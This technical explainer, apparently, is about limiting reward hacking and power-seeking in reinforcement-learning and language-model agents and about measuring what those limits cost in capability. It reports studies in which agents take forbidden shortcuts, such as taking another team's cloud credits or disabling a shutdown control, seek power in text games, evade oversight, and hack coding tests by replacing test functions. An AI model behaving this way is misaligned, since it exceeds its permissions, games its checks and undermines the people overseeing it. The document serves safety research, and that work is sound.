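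Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, needing ten more units makes a model's starting weight about 1,000 times smaller. A model that also tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory, so the agent should favour one that doesn't.

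Cohen and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches 0, so does the chance that the agent keeps returning to models in which outside events can raise its reward. The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the models the agent considers, that any accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. They support the memory assumption only indirectly, by reporting that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments.

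The agent also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some early episodes. But both guarantees apply only in the long run, and neither includes a figure for how many episodes that takes. The agent would also have to consider so many models of the world that no real computer could run it.

GRPO credits each attempt only with its own reward, so the coding agent's training resembles the boxed agent's in this respect. However, the coding agent often works without the sealed room. If it has network access, a stolen credential can help it pass its tests within the same episode, and training then reinforces the theft.

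### Power scores in text games

The most direct measurements come from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The player repeatedly chooses from a list of actions, and the benchmark labels whether each action is unethical or power-seeking. It measures power as physical energy, money, influence on other characters' well-being and social influence. *AI Deception* (2023) recounts that reinforcement-learning agents trained without ethical safeguards were the best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often.

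Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested a limit that acts only after training, a method called test-time policy shaping. They trained agents to maximise points in ten of the games, and trained classifiers to recognise unwanted actions. The shaped policy mixes two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

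The trained agent alone chooses the action at $\alpha = 0$, and the classifier alone chooses it at $\alpha = 1$. Intermediate values limit the agent only partly, so at $\alpha = 0.5$ an action that the agent was certain to take still has a probability of at least 50%.

They compared shaping with the "artificial conscience" from the original benchmark, which acts during training. The conscience leaves the game's reward unchanged but lowers the agent's estimate of an action's value when a classifier labels the action harmful. In the table, an agent that chooses actions at random has a power score of 100.

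| Agent | Power score | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100.0 | 12.0% |
| Trained with no limit | 163.7 | 29.7% |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 106.3 | 27.7% |
| Shaped after training, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 96.4 | 15.6% |
| Shaped after training, $\alpha = 1$ | 87.9 | 11.9% |
| Language model with an ethical prompt | 99.4 | 12.4% |

Both methods reduced power-seeking, but shaping lowered the agent's score much more. The artificial conscience removed 90% of the trained agent's excess power over random play and kept 89% of its advantage in points. Shaping with $\alpha = 0.5$ removed all of the excess power but kept only about 20% of the advantage in points. With $\alpha = 1$, the agent scored no better than random play. Random play also has a low power score, so some of the reduction in power may come from playing badly.

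Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that shaping produced lower violation scores than the conscience did. Shaping also has the practical advantage of not requiring the agent to be retrained. However, the scores are not fully comparable, because the shaping results are averaged over agents that each avoided a single kind of behaviour, while the conscience targeted several at once.

Shaping also worked in reverse, increasing violations by agents trained with a conscience, in some categories almost to the level of agents trained without one. A limit of this kind is therefore only as secure as the controls on who can change the classifier and its weight.

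Reducing one kind of misbehaviour sometimes increased another. Deception and spying tended to rise when power-seeking and killing fell, and vice versa, probably because the games often offer a milder misdeed as the alternative to a serious one. A designer who checked only the power score could miss an increase in deception.

The labels also contain errors. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which tests a detector of alignment failures, reports that these errors limit how well any detector can score on the benchmark. In one pair of actions, taking a mid-afternoon nap is flagged for power, but pretending to be a rich person on a guest list is not.

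### What happens when the honest route is blocked

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a current language-model agent with a mask, shield, screening or gradient routing and then measured its power-seeking. The earlier experiments in which some algorithms learned to disable an off switch used small simulated worlds.

The closest recent work changes which ways of completing a task are available to agents that have already finished training. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks, each in eight versions. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's cloud credits or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

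The table shows four of the versions. The last two counts follow from the differences that the paper reports in percentage points.

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, useful | Open | 4 |
| Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 37 |
| Permitted, useful | Open | 17 |
| Permitted, useless | Open | 1 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. This is the danger in the last row of the four-outcome table, where blocking L leaves only R. Making the shortcut useless lowered the rate, which supports the idea behind path-specific objectives. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

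Even when the official procedure was blocked, models took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five, because they could also leave the task unfinished. In one budget task, GPT-5.5 reported that it was 500 credits short and stopped, while GLM-5.1 transferred the credits from another team. The two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts. In a follow-up, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

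Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed 83 of the shortcuts by reading the records. In 69 of them, the model had opened the relevant policy before breaking it, so access to the rules was not enough to prevent the shortcuts. Thorstad, by contrast, expects capable language models to understand human values well enough to avoid the cruder misreadings of their goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent long-term planning against the user, and in 74 of the 83 cases the model had tried the official procedure first.

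The study did not include further training, where rewards could also reinforce the forbidden route. Before adding a limit, the designer should therefore check that the agent can still finish the task honestly, or at least that reporting a problem doesn't leave it worse off than cheating would.

### Measuring rare behaviour

When models rarely seek power, it is hard to tell whether a limit has worked. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had leading models administer a simulated Linux system and looked for behaviour such as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting shutdown. After correcting for the judge model's errors, they estimated rates from 0 to about 5%, though the test detected power-seeking every time a prompt explicitly asked for it. Specification gaming and resistance to changes in goals were more pronounced.

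By a standard calculation, a developer would need about 900 runs with a limit and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, that the limit had halved the rate of power-seeking from 5% to 2.5%. A few dozen runs without any power-seeking would therefore be very weak evidence that the limit works.

Questionnaires are easier to run than tests of behaviour, but a model's answers may not predict what it does. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses a test called InstrumentalEval on an open model, OLMo-3, at several points during reinforcement learning. A second model judges whether OLMo-3's answers express reasoning associated with behaviour such as evading shutdown or copying itself. Repeated testing is a good way to see whether training changes a tendency, but this test is small. The version in *Just Ask Jev* had 31 items, 9 of them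 positive, and changing a single label shifted a detector's score by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A developer could usefully test the coding agent by training two copies on the same tasks, one with the limit and one without, and leaving an unused administrator key within reach of both. The key should help in some tasks and be useless in others, so the developer can tell deliberate use from aimless exploration. The tasks should also include ways of gaining access that the limit doesn't cover. Some runs should have the limit switched off, since a low rate of power-seeking with it on may show only that the agent had no opportunity.

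## Measuring the capability cost

An agent can have a low rate of hacking or power-seeking simply because it is bad at its job, like the agents that chose actions at random in the text games. The designer therefore also has to measure the capability cost, which is how much the limit reduces performance on the true objective. This measurement depends heavily on what the limited agent is compared with.

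### Five models to compare

Suppose the designer has a set of held-out programming tasks and a reliable way to check whether the coding agent's programs work. The table compares five models. The four trained models had the same tasks and computing budget. The proxy reward is the share of tasks on which the tests passed during training. All the scores are invented.

| Model | Proxy reward | True performance |
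|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Trained with the loophole open and no limit | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Trained with the loophole closed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trained with a penalty | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Trained with the limit | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The limited run scores 0.39 higher than the unprotected run and 0.06 lower than the ideal one. The first difference measures how much better the limit is than doing nothing, and the second measures how much better it would be to fix the loophole itself. The limit also scores 0.08 higher than the penalty. On proxy reward, the limited model scores 0.22 lower than the unprotected one, but the unprotected model's extra passes are hacks.

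A developer who knows about a loophole can usually close it, so the third model exists mainly in experiments where researchers planted the loophole. Researchers have to use such experiments to estimate how much capability a model loses under a limit against unknown loopholes.

The third model is not a strict upper bound either. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained with a perfectly accurate monitor scored significantly higher than the model trained without a loophole. The researchers were surprised, and suggest that something like attempted hacking might happen even when there is no loophole.

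### Testing with the limit on and off

Each model needs one test with the loophole closed, to measure capability, and another with it open, to measure hacking. Wong and colleagues run both tests. In their medical task, they measure capability on questions where the patient doesn't suggest a diagnosis, so agreeing with the patient can't affect the score.

A model that scores low with the loophole closed may still be able to solve the problems legitimately, but be attempting a hack that no longer works. In *Steering RL Training*, the unprotected models hacked about 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem but replaced the test function anyway. Briefly retraining a model without the loophole would help to show whether it has lost the ability to solve the problems or is still attempting the hack out of habit.

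The designer should run both tests on the limited model twice, with the limit on and with it off. Testing with the limit on measures what users will get if it stays in place, and testing with it off measures what the policy has learned. The results can differ greatly, as when the Craftax agents' performance collapsed without the mask. For gradient routing, the designer should test before and after the deletion, which lowered GRAFT's scores by 3 to 7 points in some settings. Screening ends with training, so there is no limit to switch off for a second run.

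### Why one run is not enough

Most runs in *Steering RL Training* ended either with hacking fully suppressed or with a jump to a hacking rate of 40% to 60%. An average can hide this kind of split. In the example, the limited model's 0.74 could come from fifteen runs that all scored about 0.74, or from thirteen runs at 0.80 and two at 0.35. In the second case, the limit usually doesn't lower the score but has a 13% chance of failing completely, which matters a great deal to a developer who can afford to train a large model only once.

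A few runs can easily miss such failures. If hacking occurs in one run out of five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will show no hacking, and an 11% chance that ten will show none.

Significance tests don't necessarily solve this. *Steering RL Training* averaged each problem's score over three training runs and ten answers per run, then compared the averages across problems. A significant difference in that test is good evidence that the difference would hold on other problems of the same kind, but weak evidence that it would hold in a fourth training run.

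### Checking someone else's claim

A developer might report that a limit "preserves performance". With the invented figures, that is true relative to the unprotected model but not relative to the model trained without the loophole. A reviewer should ask for both comparisons, measured on the true objective.

Reporting a score as a percentage of the ideal model's score can also make a limit look less harmful than it is. A limited model that scored 0.40 would keep half of the ideal model's performance, but only a fifth of the improvement from clean training, which raised the score from 0.30 to 0.80. The limited model in the table kept 88% of that improvement.

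A test can detect the harm done by forbidding an action only if the agent needs that action on at least one of the test's tasks. The reviewer should look for tasks where the limit is likely to get in the way, such as a request to write new tests when the limit blocks access to the test folder.

### A lower ceiling or slower learning

A limit on actions can reduce the best result that any amount of training could reach. If $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $\Pi_L$ is the set the limit permits, then

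$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_L} J_{\text{true}}(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

The left side can't be larger, because every permitted policy was also available without the limit. Screening doesn't forbid any policy, so it doesn't change this ceiling and affects only which policy training finds.

Suppose a mask wrongly forbids the only solution to 5% of the coding tasks. The agent can then score at most 95%, however long it trains. If those tasks are of ordinary difficulty, the model trained without the loophole solves 80% of them, so the blocked tasks account for 4 of the 6 points lost to the limit in the example. The other 2 points come from the remaining tasks, where the limited agent might still catch up. A test set without the blocked tasks would show a loss of only about 2 points.

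The designer can plot true performance against training steps for both models to tell whether the limit lowered the performance ceiling or only slowed learning. If the gap closes with further training, the limit only slowed learning. If the curves level off at different heights, the limit may have lowered the ceiling, although training can also get stuck below the ceiling.

### Useless actions and useful shortcuts

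A limit can't raise the highest reward an agent could achieve, but it can help the agent get closer to it. Suppose the agent has ten actions and must take five particular ones in a row to finish a task. Choosing at random, it succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts. If the designer removes five useless actions, it succeeds once in 3,125 attempts, so it gets a reward to learn from 32 times as often.

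Suppose one of the ten actions is a legitimate shortcut that finishes the task in two steps. A random agent finds that route once in 100 attempts. If the designer masks the shortcut, the agent must find the five-step route by choosing among nine actions at each step, and it succeeds once in 59,049 attempts. For the coding agent, the shortcut might be a command that renames a function in every file at once, which the designer masked because it could also change the tests.

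Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, compared sets of steering actions in a driving simulator. The full set in the table had 11 wheel positions between −0.5 and 0.5, on a scale where −1 and 1 are the sharpest possible turns. One alternative kept only the five positions nearest the centre. Another masked every position more than two away from the current one. The rest let the agent adjust the wheel by up to 0.2 at a time. The target was 60% of the highest average reward that any method reached. The totals in the last column are calculated from the success rates for each type of route.

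| Steering actions | Training steps to reach target | Successful test drives |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustments, between −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.02 million | 43 of 55 |
| Five fixed positions | 1.41 million | 35 of 55 |
| Adjustments, between −1 and 1 | 1.66 million | 20 of 55 |
| All 11 positions | 1.88 million | 35 of 55 |
| Mask around the current position | 2.75 million | 35 of 55 |

Reaching the target in fewer steps did not lead to more successful test drives. Three of the methods tied on the test drives, though the mask needed almost twice as many steps to reach the target as the five fixed positions. Adjustments over the wider range reached the target sooner than the full set but led to far fewer successful drives.

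Sets with only three wheel positions did worse in training, probably because they gave the car too few ways to steer. Allowing the sharpest turns also led to lower and less stable rewards. Removing those turns helped on these roads, but in a town with tighter corners it could leave the car unable to get round them.

The 55 test drives provide less evidence than 55 independent tests would. The agent attempted each of 11 routes five times and always took its most probable action. Most of the reported success rates are what one would expect if it completed each route either every time or never, so the results may be closer to 11 independent tests.

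### Masking, replacement and projection on the same task

Comparisons between kinds of limit are most useful when every limit enforces the same rule. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) made such a comparison between three ways of keeping an agent within a set of safe states. It tested masking, replacement (which works like a post-shield) and projection (which swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one).

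In Krasowski and colleagues' main task, the agent had to keep a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, hovering at one point despite random disturbances. They trained each combination of limit and learning algorithm ten times. The table gives the average reward in the final tests for three of the five algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better. Replacement actions were chosen at random from the safe ones. The percentages in brackets are the share of steps on which the limit changed the agent's action. Masking has no percentage because they measured its interventions by the size of the safe set.

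| Algorithm | Violation rate with no limit | No limit | Masking | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| TD3, continuous actions | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| PPO, list of actions | 0 | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) |

No limited agent violated the safety rule. In the first two rows, the limits also raised the reward, but only because the unprotected agents had failed at the task. The last row is a better test of how much the limits reduce reward, because the unprotected agent learned to hover safely. Compared with that agent's reward, replacement lowered it by 0.02, masking by 0.14 and projection by 0.23.

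Replacement performed best on average across the five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues found that projection often moved an action only to the edge of the safe set, which left few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors could also make the projection calculation fail. Reward was often higher when there were fewer interventions, though the first row is an exception.

A fixed penalty for each intervention improved the average reward of both replacement and projection. For projection in the last row, the penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.24 and cut interventions from 46% of steps to 2%. The safety check was exact here, so the agent could avoid the penalty only by choosing safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the same penalty could lead to reward hacking in other environments.

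The limited agents performed better at the start of training and learned about as fast as the unprotected ones, or faster. In some cases, though, an unprotected agent might learn more about its environment by trying unsafe actions. And if a rule is too cautious, a self-driving car could satisfy it by standing at the side of the road forever.

These were simple tasks with known physics, so the ranking may not carry over to language-model agents. More recently, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested a shield on a task where an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. Over five runs, the shielded agents quickly learned to do this, while the unshielded ones kept getting caught and earned little reward. The shield clearly helped, but measuring its cost would require comparing the shielded agents with one that learned the task by other means.

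### Costs in reward-hacking benchmarks

For language models, the benchmarks compare ways of using a monitor. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, penalties from a language-model judge left final performance slightly above the starting model's, and penalties from a probe left it slightly below. Both results were far below that of the model trained without the loophole, so ordinary penalties removed nearly all the benefit of training. But in the medical task, their best methods reduced performance little or not at all.

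False alarms are an important cause of lost capability. In *Steering RL Training*, models trained with more accurate monitors performed better, with a correlation of 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. The study's judge caught about 85% to 95% of hacks when its verdicts set a penalty, but its overall accuracy was low. The penalty still gave some protection against hacking, but it significantly reduced coding performance. A developer who reported only the share of hacks caught would have missed this reduction.

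Khalifa and colleagues tested their penalised Countdown-Code models on programming problems outside the training environment. Raising the penalty cut the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another. Measurements of capability cost should also include unfamiliar tasks, because a limit could damage skills that the training tasks don't use.

### The labour and computing needed to build a limit

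A limit can leave performance unchanged and still take a lot of effort to build. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes writing a shield's environment model as considerable work that requires expertise many reinforcement-learning practitioners lack. The paper's software generates the model automatically, but only for the paper's own collection of grid worlds. The risk calculation runs once, before training.

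Masking and replacement also add computation throughout training. A mask has to check every action on the list, so a longer list takes more computation. Replacement can take less, because it only has to check the chosen action and have one safe alternative ready.

Monitors also add computing time. An ordinary run in *Steering RL Training* took about 3 hours on four GPUs (12 GPU-hours). A run that recorded the model's internal activations for a probe took about 3.5 hours on five GPUs (17.5 GPU-hours), or 46% more GPU time. The researchers thought that better engineering could reduce this. Manifund's funding page, *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, lists the project's total cost as $7,909, including $884 for the judge.

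The more expensive runs cost about $60 each, so training the four models in the comparison ten times each would cost about $2,400. That is affordable for a model with 4 billion parameters, but few developers could repeat a frontier training run forty times. Most would have to measure the capability loss on smaller models, then check a single large run for signs that the limit reduces capability more at that scale.
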